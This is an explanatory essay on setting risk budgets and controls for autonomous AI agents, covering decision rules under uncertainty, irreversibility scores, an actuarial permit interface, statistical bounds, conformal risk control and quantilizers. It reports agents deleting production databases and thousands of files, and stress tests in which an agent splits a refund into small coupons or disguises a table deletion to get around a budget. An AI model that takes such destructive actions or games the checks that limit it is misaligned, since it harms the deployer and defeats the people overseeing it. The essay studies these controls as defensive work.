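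Sniedovich's objection matters once there are two unknowns, because the budget can then depend on a doubtful guess. Suppose the probability of occasional errors is also in doubt, both estimates could be wrong by the same number of percentage points, and the target is $2,000 a month. The managers still put the probability of complete failure at 2%. If they put occasional errors at 10%, the $10,000 cap is more robust, with a margin of 9.5 points against 8.0 for the $50,000 cap. At 80%, the $50,000 cap is more robust, with a margin of 1.6 points against less than 1 for the $10,000 cap.

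Sniedovich recommends examining the entire range of possibilities, or a good sample of it. But if the managers let the failure probability range from 0% to 100% and plan for the worst value, they again get a cap of zero. They need a way to examine the whole range without basing the cap on its worst value.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that uses a computer model to test proposed decisions against many possible futures. People can use it without first agreeing on how likely each future is. The chain could use this method to choose its cap.

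1. The managers agree on the caps to compare, on what counts as success, and on the unknowns, such as how often the agent fails, how long a failure goes unnoticed and how much money the bank recovers.
2. Analysts simulate each cap under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those unknowns. They choose the combinations to cover the possibilities and make no claim about which are likely.
3. A search algorithm finds the conditions that best separate the runs where a cap succeeds from those where it fails.
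4. The analysts work out how probable those conditions would have to be to change the decision, and compare the result with whatever evidence exists.
5. The managers use what they have learned to design better options, and test those too.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. When the port next upgraded a container terminal, it could protect the terminal against extreme flooding for an extra 1% of the upgrade's cost. Five quantities were deeply uncertain: when melting ice might start to raise the sea abruptly, how fast the sea would then rise, how far storms and tides would push the water above its average level, how long the terminal would last, and how much flooding the port would tolerate.

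They tested 500 combinations of these five. For each, they averaged the savings over 700 equally likely versions of the better-understood part of sea-level rise. Protection paid for itself in only 173 combinations, although in a few it saved up to 20 times its cost. Most of the successes met three conditions: an early and rapid contribution from ice, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and a large increase in the swings around average sea level. Protection paid for itself in 109 of the 113 combinations that met all three.

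Sriver and colleagues then calculated that protection was worth buying only if these conditions had at least a 7% chance of occurring together. Two sets of projections put the chance of the ice condition at 14% to 16%, so the other two conditions would each need a probability of about 67%. The port had no experience of terminals lasting that long, and the required increase in the swings was at the high end of the scientific evidence, so the port could reasonably decide against protection. An extended analysis of four facilities found one where protection might be worthwhile. A conventional analysis, which assigned probabilities to nearly everything at the start, led to a similar recommendation.

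The chain can do the fourth step by hand. If the agent doesn't fail completely, raising the cap from $10,000 to $50,000 earns an extra $5,000 or $1,000, which averages $3,000. If it does fail, the higher cap loses an extra $40,000. The increase is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is below 3/43, or about 7%, which matches the port's figure by coincidence. Calculating the threshold first lets the managers see which disagreements matter. If one of them puts the probability of failure at 10% and another at 20%, both should choose $10,000, so they don't need to settle the argument.

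Robust decision making still uses some probabilities. To calculate the port's threshold, Sriver and colleagues grouped the combinations by whether they met the three conditions and gave equal weight to those within each group. They note that the threshold would be higher if the futures with the largest savings were less likely than the rest. A full analysis also needs a simulation model, which may cost more than the agent saves, and analysts can test only the futures that someone thought to include.

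### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a person can always attach some probability to an event, however little they know, and that rules that seem to avoid probabilities only hide them. The chain's table partly supports this view. A manager who applies maxmin expected utility with a bound of 10% chooses the same cap as someone who believes the probability of failure is exactly 10%. A manager who uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.2 acts like someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of complete failure and an 80% chance of a reliable agent. A cap of zero is best for anyone who thinks the probability of complete failure is above 29%, however they divide the remaining probability.

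More generally, the complete class theorems in statistics show that, under broad conditions, any decision rule worth considering is the best one for some set of prior probabilities, or is a limit of such rules. In 1954, three years after proposing minimax regret, Savage himself published axioms under which a consistent person acts as if they had a single probability for each event. In the experiment with AI agents, the conventional agents were certain of one extreme of the permitted odds, but the paper acknowledges that an agent that spread its belief evenly over those odds would have chosen the same option as the worst-case agent.

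The usual reply is that the existence of a suitable prior doesn't help anyone find it. With the even split, a manager who puts the probability of complete failure at 2% should choose a cap of $50,000, and one who puts it at 20% should choose $10,000. If neither has any evidence, the theory gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Treating every case as equally likely doesn't help much either, because the cap then depends on how the managers divide up the cases. With three cases, complete failure gets a probability of one third and the cap should be zero. If the managers had instead described seven varieties of reliable agent and seven of error-prone agent, complete failure would get one fifteenth, or 6.7%, and the cap should be $50,000.

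The Bayesians are right, though, that choosing a cap commits the chain to a view about the odds. The managers can check a $50,000 cap by asking whether they would also sign a statement that the probability of complete failure is below 7%.

### Matching the rule to the deployer

A deployer with even rough evidence for an upper bound on failure should probably use maxmin expected utility, because the cap then depends on evidence that others can challenge. If there are only a few caps and cases, the calculation takes a few minutes. Robust decision making suits a larger organisation that has the resources to build a model and whose managers disagree about several unknowns. A smaller organisation can still use the method's main idea by calculating the probability at which the decision would change.

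Without a credible bound, the choice depends on how much the deployer would lose by being cautious. A workshop whose owner can pay the invoices in an hour a week loses little by following maximin and keeping the cap at zero. A chain whose competitors are already saving money with agents could lose a lot by waiting, so it has more reason to use minimax regret, provided the ceiling determines which caps it compares. Info-gap analysis is most useful to a deployer with one dominant unknown and a firm target, such as recovering the price of a subscription.

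The furniture chain has no long record and no model. Its managers think the probability of complete failure is well under 17% but cannot show that it is under 7%, so they should choose $10,000. This choice assumes, as the last column of their table does, that an agent that fails completely loses exactly its cap. An agent with a $10,000 purchasing budget could lose far more than that if it can also sign a lease or delete the customer database.

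## Deciding what the budget counts

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took a single call to the cloud provider and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The provider later restored the data from off-site backups, so the final loss depended on another company's precautions.

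A spending cap would not have helped, because if such a call cost $5, it would use only 0.05% of the furniture chain's $10,000 monthly budget. The chain could count things other than money, but each of those measures also leaves something out.

| Unit | Harm it bounds | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Bad payments, orders and refunds | Deletions, leaks and promises that involve no payment |
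| Tokens, the pieces of text that model providers bill for | The bill from an agent stuck in a loop | Any damage that takes only a few words to order |
| Number of actions | How far a runaway agent gets | The size of each action |
| Irreversible effects | Losses that nobody can undo | Large but reversible losses, and wrongly labelled actions |
| Records touched | Mass deletion and bulk copying | Damage to one vital record |
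| Human review time | Overloaded reviewers who approve without reading | Everything that never reaches a reviewer |

Token budgets mainly protect the deployer from its own computing bill, which can be large. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a test of very long coding tasks in which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, point out that an agent can respect a spending cap and use up the budget without producing anything. Their system makes the agent save a draft or partial result once it has spent a substantial amount.

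The difference between counting actions and counting records matters most for deletions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a limit of 1,000 deleted files would have stopped it after about two seconds. A limit of 1,000 actions might not have stopped it, because one command can delete a whole folder.

### Counting irreversible actions

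In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 for a fully reversible action, such as reading a database, to 1 for a fully irreversible one, such as authorising the release of a weapon. The scores add up, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it again. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones have a limit of 5 each and 25 together, so they cannot all use their full individual budgets.

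This budget is easy to explain and needs no probabilities, but the agent pauses only after reaching the limit, so a drone at 4.9 could still take an action that scores 1. Sahoo also requires agents to submit their plans with projected scores, so a commander could make the limit a hard cap by rejecting plans that would exceed it.

The scale is harder to fix. Sahoo's scores account for how many people or things an action affects, but they cannot exceed 1. Deleting a customer database can therefore use no more of the budget than sending one irreversible email, and a drone could take five of the worst possible actions before it had to pause. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) makes the related argument that counting every effect as one unit is unsafe if the unit understates irreversible effects and too strict to use if it treats every effect as the worst.

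Somebody also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

- no effect, where the agent may act freely
- restorable, where it may act and then notify someone
- compensable at a known cost, where it must ask or use a pre-approved budget
- hard to recover, where it must ask every time
- irreversible, where it may never act alone

Only the compensable class gets a budget. This makes sense, because a known repair cost gives the budget an amount to count.

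Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with 75 of the draft labels. Of the 73 ratings that differed, 67 were stricter than the draft. The two rounds differed partly over whether to count outsiders who might see a change, and over who has the authority to reverse it.

The right label can also change over time. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit in all four tests. When someone else had edited the file in the meantime, restoring the copy also erased that person's work, again in all four tests.

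*Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that only changing the tools can reduce the unavoidable cost of undoing actions. For example, a cloud provider could wait a week before carrying out each deletion. This would help many deployers more than a better scoring system would.

### The Actuarial Action Interface

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a more ambitious common unit, an estimate of how much risk each action adds. Its Actuarial Action Interface is a program that sits between the agent and its tools, so the agent never holds the password to the database or the bank account. The program handles each request as follows.

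1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The program puts the action into one of seven classes. It uses fixed questions about what the action does, such as whether it moves money or binds an outside party, and ignores the name of the tool.
3. It looks up the safe default for that class, a weaker action that records what the agent wanted to do.
4. It quotes a reserve, an estimate of the extra risk of the proposed action compared with the safe default, plus a margin for error.
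5. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the program sets that amount aside and issues a signed permit. Otherwise it carries out the safe default or refers the request to a person.
6. Just before execution, it checks that neither the action nor the relevant data has changed since the quote. If something has changed, the permit is void.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | The action itself |
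| Additive write | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Update a row | Record the change without applying it |
| Destructive | Delete a table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a large refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

The contract fixes these defaults in advance. If a deployer could choose the default after seeing the quote, it could pick a risky one to make the proposed action look less risky by comparison.

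Actions in the first three classes don't count against the budget, which leaves gaps. If an agent adds a fraudster's bank account to an internal list of suppliers, this counts as an additive write and uses none of the budget, although later payments may go to that account. Reading counts only against a separate read budget, and Chen leaves how to budget for privacy to future work.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the toll, the quantity that the reserve estimates. For an action a with safe default a₀, it is

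toll(a) = ρ(loss if the agent does a) − ρ(loss if it does a₀)

where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Chen's standard choice is ρ(L) = (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], in which E is the average over possible outcomes and a larger γ gives more weight to the worst ones. A negative toll counts as zero.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent wants to pay a $7,500 invoice that has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and drafting the payment for approval costs nothing. The average loss from paying is $75. With losses measured in dollars, the toll is about $111 if γ is 0.0001 and about $2,950 if γ is 0.001. The toll depends on a probability the company doesn't know and on γ, the degree of caution it has to choose. Chen's margin for error is meant to cover mistakes in the estimate, but it requires a valid statistical bound on the charge.

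### Splitting an action

When a fixed threshold exempts small payments from the budget, an agent can get around the budget by splitting a large payment. In one of Chen's stress tests, a $500 refund needs a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocks it. When the agent issues ten $50 coupons instead, each counts as a small payment, and the full $500 goes out without being charged to the budget.

The companion paper prevents this by adding up exposure within an underwriting boundary, such as all payments from one merchant to one customer within a set period. If exposure within the boundary is E and a function Φ gives the total charge for that exposure, an action that adds ΔE costs

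Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

When these charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on exposure at the start and end. Splitting an action into smaller ones therefore doesn't reduce the total. In the coupon test, Φ is zero for the first $50 and rises by $1.50 for every further dollar. The first coupon adds no charge and each of the other nine adds 75, so the total is again 675.

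A budget of 500 would still allow seven coupons before the money ran out. Chen therefore also works out the total cost of a split payment before allowing any part of it. This works only if the program can recognise in advance that the coupons are parts of one payment.

The proof assumes that the program detects every exposure and updates the total before pricing the next action. It also assumes that past actions within the boundary affect the risk only through that total. The proof does not cover an agent that gets a fresh total by opening a new session or acting through a subsidiary. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) prevents this by adding up all exposure under common control, which requires a shared ledger.

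Disguised actions are a separate problem. In another stress test, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. An early version of the interface classed this as an external commitment, counted it as 230 instead of 1,000 against a budget of 500, and allowed it. A stricter version, which inspects the command itself, blocked it.

### What the tests found

Chen measured how much authority the interface releases at different budgets. The authority released is the weighted share of the agent's side-effecting actions that the interface allows.

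| Environment | Source of the actions | Reserve needed to release half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with 5 scenarios | 289 |
| Retail service | 30 published recordings | 576 |
| Airline service | 30 published recordings | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 360 recordings from three models | 6,457 |

One passage of the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested. But the paper also reports that the interface released 55% of authority at that budget, which is consistent with a figure of 6,457.

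Chen attributes the 22-fold spread to how hard it is to reverse the worst actions in each environment. That is plausible, but the spread also depends on the reserves the contract assigns. Deleting a table requires a reserve of about 6,400 in the database environment but only 1,000 in the stress tests. With the lower figure, the spread would probably have been much smaller.

The refund simulator gives the most encouraging result. Its losses include the cost of wrongly refusing customers, so blocking everything does not count as success. The average loss was $302 without the interface. With a budget of 400, the interface released 63% of authority and the average loss fell to $52. With a budget of 1,000, it released all authority and the benefit disappeared.

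In the database tests, protection ended abruptly once the budget slightly exceeded the charge for a destructive action. With a budget of 6,250, the agents deleted no tables and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of the runs included a destructive action and the average loss was $947, not far below the $1,075 without any control.

Chen also tested gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a live Postgres database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clear out rows that looked stale. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented a $1,350 loss in each of the 15 runs of the first task and a $700 loss in each of the 15 runs of the second.

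These amounts never vary because the contract assigns them to the mistakes, and the $1,350 is not an observed business loss. The interface was also very unlikely to fail, since both deletions needed reserves more than ten times the budget. A ban on all deletions would have prevented the same losses.

When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the table in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Once the budget was large enough to allow the deletion, the outcome depended on whether the model proposed it. The tests therefore show that the interface applies its rules consistently, including to live models, but not that its charges match real losses or that it works better than a short list of banned actions.

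### One unit or several budgets

Losses with a credible dollar figure should be counted in dollars against a single budget, because the limit applies to their total. The furniture maker can lose $200,000 in all. Separate budgets of $150,000 for payments and $150,000 for orders would each be under that limit, but together they would allow $300,000 in losses.

Measuring different risks in a common unit is dangerous when the conversion rate is a guess. Suppose the company allows its agent $20,000 a day and counts each customer record it sends outside as $50. On a day without payments, the agent could use the allowance meant for timber to send out the bank details of 400 customers, which might cost those customers $1 million.

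Bhati proposes budgets for money, risk and human attention, and describes an agent's permitted autonomy as the region where all three have room. But his formula for choosing a plan combines them into one score:

value − λ × cost − μ × expected failure loss − ν × human attention

The weights λ, μ and ν let a plan's low cost offset its high risk, although some security and policy rules remain absolute. The formula also needs an expected loss, which the deployer lacks. Bhati offers the formula as a concept and has not tested it. Without reliable probabilities, three separate limits are easier to defend than the weighted score.

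Software can enforce several limits at once. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a system that tracks tokens, tool calls, computing time and cost separately, and reports which of them is closest to its limit. Tripathi and colleagues allow an action only if it passes every check, including those on data access, tools, budget and approval.

The furniture maker should do the same, with one budget in dollars, separate counts for harms that have no credible price, and bans on harms that are unacceptable even once. An action would have to fit within what remains of every budget it affects.

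| Action | Cash paid today | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | $7,500 | Charge $7,500 |
| Sign a five-year lease at $3,000 a month | $3,000 | Charge $180,000, so the daily cap blocks it |
| Delete 500 old orders that have a tested backup | $0 | Charge the cost of restoring them, and count 500 records |
| Confirm a delivery date in standard wording | $0 | Count one commitment |
| Promise that a cot meets a safety standard | $0 | Draft only |
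| Email 400 customers' bank details to a stranger | $0 | Ban |
| Switch off the fans in the paint-spraying room | $0 | Ban |

Data disclosure needs its own rule because no payment can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi never allow an agent to disclose data on its own authority. Their software also requires approval when an agent that has read data tries to send something to an address that is not on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The software would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

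Legal commitments vary more. A lease states what the company will owe, so the dollar account can cover it. A safety promise states no amount, and one careless sentence could create liability for every cot sold. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly treats regulatory filings as a separate class of irreversible actions with legal effect. The budget can count commitments in standard wording, because a person has already approved the wording and each one carries a small, familiar risk. Any other commitment should remain a draft until a person signs it.

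Even a count is unsuitable for physical harm, because a budget of three fan shutdowns a week would allow the agent to endanger the painters three times. If the agent must control equipment at all, a separate safety device should block dangerous settings regardless of what the agent requests.

A budget that counts actions also needs to limit the size of each one, or a message to 10,000 customers would count the same as a message to one. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a fixed ceiling on the consequences of any single action, with human approval required to exceed it. It adds that the ceiling is not enough on its own, because many small actions can add up to a large loss.

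These approvals use up human attention. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the software sent 1,904 approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run. If the furniture maker's agent handled 100 similar jobs a day and each approval took two minutes, reviewing them would take more than five hours a day. The company should therefore set a daily limit on review time based on the hours its staff have available, and requests beyond that limit should wait until the next day.

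## Charging an action when its loss has no known distribution

The furniture maker's agent pays a $7,500 invoice for timber. Nobody knows how likely the invoice is to be false, but the company cannot lose more than $7,500 on the payment, so it charges the full $7,500 to the day's risk budget. A supplier's promise to refund unhappy customers does not lower the charge, because a fraudster would promise the same.

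Face value is a poor forecast of losses. Most invoices are honest, so over a year the charges will add up to many times the losses. But charging face value requires no data about past losses, and if every action is charged this way, the combined losses from actions under a budget cannot exceed that budget.

An agent's running costs can have a face value too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, divide a task into steps, each with a limited number of attempts and a check that the agent cannot alter. When a late step fails its check, it may send work back to an earlier step, which then gets its attempts back. If the task allows R of these repairs, the most attempts it can make is

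(R + 1) × the total attempts allowed across all steps

Five steps with three attempts each and two repairs allow 45 attempts if each repair can rerun all five steps, or $90 if each attempt may spend $2. The repair limit must cover the whole task, because two steps with separate limits could send work back to each other forever. Software must also enforce the limit. When Bhardwaj and colleagues audited their own work, they found six declared bounds that nothing enforced.

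### Creating a face value where none exists

Some actions have no maximum loss. An agent that sells shares short borrows them, sells them and must later buy them back. If it shorts 1,000 shares at $20 and the price rises to $100, the company loses $80,000, and the price could rise further. A prefunded account holding $5,000 can limit the loss to that amount, but only if the broker agrees not to claim more. Ordinary margin accounts do not include that agreement. An option to buy the shares at $25 limits the loss to $5,000 plus the option's price. An automatic order to buy them back at $25 does not guarantee a limit, because the price could jump from $24 to $60 overnight.

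Open-ended contracts need a written maximum so that the company has a figure to charge against the agent's risk budget. If the agent agrees to pay a haulier's costs "up to $4,000 in total" rather than "as incurred", the company can charge $4,000.

Delayed settlement gives the company time to cancel payments, but it can cancel all of them only if the delay is at least as long as the time it takes to notice a problem. The furniture maker takes five working days to notice, during which a faulty agent can send $100,000. If the bank holds each payment for one day, the company can recover only the last day's $20,000. A hold of five working days would let it cancel everything, if its suppliers would accept the wait.

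A backup limits the loss from a deletion to the cost of restoring the data and redoing the work since the last copy. If restoring takes four hours at $500 an hour and re-entering lost orders would cost up to $3,000, the charge is $5,000. This requires a tested backup that the agent cannot access, unlike the backup at PocketOS.

None of these devices works for leaked data, because a leak can't be undone. The company can only limit what the agent is able to leak, for instance by showing it only the last four digits of a bank account number. Similarly, Chen's interface treats a payment that also binds an outside party as an external commitment, on the grounds that no budget can set a charge for reversing an obligation when the other party must agree to the reversal.

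### Charging by the mean and standard deviation

Suppose a timber importer has an agent that buys shipments worth up to $200,000 each. If each shipment is charged to the budget at face value, a single one might use up a month's budget, although nearly all of them arrive as ordered. The importer would like to charge less, but this weakens the budget. At $20,000 per shipment, a $200,000 budget would allow ten shipments, which could lose $2 million in total. A charge below face value protects the importer only as far as the assumptions behind it hold, so the importer still needs a hard cap on the shipments' total face value.

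The least demanding statistical charge uses only the mean loss μ and the standard deviation σ, and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, states that for any t above zero,

P(loss ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

To prove it, take any u ≥ 0. Whenever the loss is at least μ + t, (loss − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². The average of (loss − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so the probability of such a loss is at most (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². Setting u = σ²/t minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

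For a 99% bound, the importer sets the right-hand side to 1% and gets a charge of μ + σ√99, which is about $50,700 for a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. The worst-case expected shortfall is the same. It is the highest average loss in the worst 1% of cases that is possible with that mean and standard deviation. One distribution that reaches it has a loss of about $500 in 99% of cases and $50,700 in the other 1%. Under a normal distribution, the expected shortfall would be only $14,300. At 99.9%, the worst-case figure is $159,000 and the normal figure is $17,800, so an importer that assumes a normal distribution without evidence could undercharge by a factor of nine.

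The bound is only as reliable as the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and the importer may be unable to estimate either when losses have heavy tails. Suppose that whenever the size of a loss doubles, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of about 2.8. The mean is then finite but the standard deviation is infinite. The importer can still calculate a standard deviation from its records, but the result won't converge as records accumulate. A million shipments would typically give a figure about three times as large as a thousand would. If the probability fell by less than a factor of two, the mean would be infinite too. Real losses can't exceed everything the importer has, but that limit may be far larger than any loss in its records.

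### How a cap makes learning possible

Now suppose the importer limits each run of the agent, one purchase from start to finish, to $50,000. The Cantelli charge is now higher than face value and therefore useless. But every loss lies between zero and $50,000, so the mean and standard deviation are certain to exist, and the importer can bound the mean from its records. If B is the cap and n the number of independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality implies that with confidence 1 − δ,

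true mean ≤ observed mean + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the true mean is at most $1,940 above the observed one. Halving this margin takes four times as many runs. Lowering the cap reduces the margin without more runs. At a cap of $5,000, 1,000 runs give a margin of $194, which would take 100,000 runs at the original cap.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the losses vary. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares with it, uses the observed variance v:

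true mean ≤ observed mean + √(2v ln(2/δ) / n) + 7B ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Kotte tested 716 combinations of language models, datasets and settings. At strict error targets, the Hoeffding bound was tight enough to certify 51 of them, and the Bernstein bound was tight enough to certify 72. When losses are rare, the importer can get an even tighter bound by counting the runs with any loss, calculating an upper bound on how often such runs occur, and assuming each one loses the full $50,000.

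| Record of 1,000 runs | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | $1,940 | $430 | $150 |
| One loss of $50,000 | $1,990 | $620 | $240 |
| 100 losses of $2,000 | $2,140 | $680 | $5,850 |

These are upper limits on the mean loss per run, each with 95% confidence. The importer has to pick a method before it looks at the record, since taking the lowest of the three afterwards would reduce the confidence. For the same reason, it should fix the number of runs in advance rather than check after each run and stop when the figure looks good. The runs also have to be independent, so they can't share a flaw.

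Azuma's inequality relaxes the last condition by letting each step depend on earlier ones, provided each has a firm limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies it to agents that may take 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each. The chance of using 100,000 tokens more than expected is then at most about 1 in 67,000, and the chance of using 50,000 more is at most 6%. The software that runs the agents enforces the limit on each step, so these bounds hold however the model behaves. But the expected total is the sum of each step's expected use given the steps before it, and a faulty agent can push that sum up to the maximum.

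A bound on the mean also doesn't limit the loss on any one run, which can still be $50,000. Even for total spending, a high-probability guarantee is looser than a cap. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) proves such a guarantee for a method with a budget for extra spending, and states that the guarantee is not a strict hard cap. Suppose the budget averages $1 a task over 1,000 tasks, and no single task can receive more than $50. By the paper's formula, with 95% confidence, total extra spending stays below about $1,600, which is 60% over the nominal $1,000.

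### The worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation allows for the possibility that the future will differ somewhat from the record. The deployer considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the data and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. In the form given by *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), it solves

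min over w of [ max over P with D(P, P₀) < ε of E_P[f(w, x)] ]

where w is the decision, x the unknown outcome, f the loss, P₀ the distribution in the record, D a measure of distance and ε the radius. This is maxmin expected utility with the set of distributions drawn around a record. The Cantelli charge follows the same logic, using the set of all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation.

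The choice of distance can matter more than the radius. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the importer has seen ten losses of $2,000, for a mean of $20 per run, and never a full loss of $50,000. A set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure, contains only distributions that reweight outcomes already in the record. It might allow the frequency of $2,000 losses to rise from 1% to 5%, and the mean to $100, but it would never include a $50,000 loss, however large the radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) criticises such sets for this reason.

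The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much probability has to move and how far, so sets based on it can include outcomes that nobody has seen. With a radius of $100, the worst-case mean is $120, for example because 0.2% of the runs move from no loss to $50,000. The same paper warns that these sets can include unrealistic distributions and make decisions overcautious. Choosing a radius also involves a judgment about probability, since an importer that chooses $100 is assuming that full losses occur in no more than about 1 run in 500. If the runs are independent and the losses capped, the importer can calculate a radius statistically, but the method then depends on the same conditions as Hoeffding's inequality.

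Recent applications mostly concern the language models that agents run on. *DRO-InstructZero* (2025), for example, describes a method for choosing a model's prompt. The method scores each candidate under the worst weighting of the test conditions within a set radius of a reference weighting, then tries the candidate with the best score. The importer could choose its agent's instructions this way, so that they still work if it has more foreign suppliers next year. This seems a better use of the method than setting charges, because a rough radius may be good enough to rank two sets of instructions even when it is too rough to set a dollar charge for a shipment.

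### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control decides which actions the agent may take alone. A separate model scores each proposed action for danger, and any action that scores above a threshold goes to a person. To set the threshold, the deployer collects n past actions whose outcomes it knows, and chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions it would have let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

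Adding 1 counts the next action as certain to be harmful and get through. With 999 past payments and α at 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones, so the probability that the next payment is harmful and gets through is at most 1%. This holds even if the scoring model is bad, although a bad model will send far more payments to a person.

If no payment can exceed $50,000, an α of 1% limits the expected loss per payment to $500, which could serve as the charge. The smallest possible α is 1/(n + 1), so with 999 past payments the charge cannot be below $50. Hoeffding's margin of $1,940 is much wider, partly because it holds for 95% of the records the importer might have collected, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average across them.

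The guarantee assumes that the past actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. New suppliers, a model update, a change of season or a fraudster who adapts to the scoring model can break this assumption. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and a standard method of adjusting the threshold along the way did not help. In all these cases the model's error rate on the new data was above the target before any filtering, which made the test hard, but a deployer whose agent takes on new work could easily face the same situation.

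*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate phone apps, where a "Guardian" model scores each tap, swipe or piece of typing. Setting α to 1% limits the harmful actions the agent takes alone to an average of 1% of all the actions it proposes. The paper describes the limit as 1% of autonomous actions, but if half of the proposals go to a person, up to 2% of the actions the agent takes alone could be harmful.

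An average over whole actions can also hide violations in the most dangerous fields. In a payment, a wrong account number is far more dangerous than a wrong message to the supplier. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each type of field its own threshold. Destination fields, such as recipients and accounts, made up about 12% of the fields in its tests, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of destination fields. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet every attacked destination field got through.

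With separate thresholds and a 1% limit, the violation rate for these fields was at most 0.3% across six language models. But the agents scored only 9% to 15% on the paper's measure of usefulness, and the scoring method had access to the attacker's text, which a real deployer would not have. The most dangerous fields, passwords and other credentials, were so rare in the data that the lowest limit it could support for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare fields with other high-risk ones, so the rare fields lose their separate guarantee.

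*Green SARC* (2026) describes a related method that sets the charge directly. A gate predicts how many tokens an action will use, adds a margin based on past prediction errors, and allows the action only if the total fits the action's budget. If the margin covers 99% of errors, each action has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its budget, under the same assumption of exchangeability. An agent that takes 500 actions a week could then exceed these budgets five times a week on average, which is tolerable for tokens but much less so for bank transfers.

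### Quantilizers

The methods so far need records of the agent's own losses or a list of possible ones. A quantilizer needs only a trusted baseline, such as the purchases an experienced human buyer would make. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 paper. The agent ranks the baseline's actions by how good they look and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often the baseline would choose each. With q = 1 it imitates the buyer, and as q approaches zero it gets closer to always taking the action that looks best.

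Let D(a) be the probability that the baseline takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the baseline can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected loss is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If the importer's human buyer loses an average of $300 per shipment through bad purchases, an agent that picks from the best tenth of what the buyer might do loses at most $3,000 per shipment on average. The importer can calculate this limit without knowing which purchases are bad or what could be wrong with them. The calculation requires the buyer's average loss, which the importer may be able to take from years of accounts, whereas the agent has no such history.

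The factor can compound when the agent chooses many times. Suppose the buyer goes to an unknown supplier for one order in ten, and unknown suppliers always look cheapest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer always chooses an unknown supplier. If each such order costs an extra $50 on average, the quantilizer's extra cost over ten orders is $500, compared with $50 for the buyer, which is still within a factor of ten. But suppose the disaster happens only if ten orders in a row go to unknown suppliers. The quantilizer does this every time, while the buyer would do it once in ten billion sequences. In general, the worst factor over k steps is (1/q)^k.

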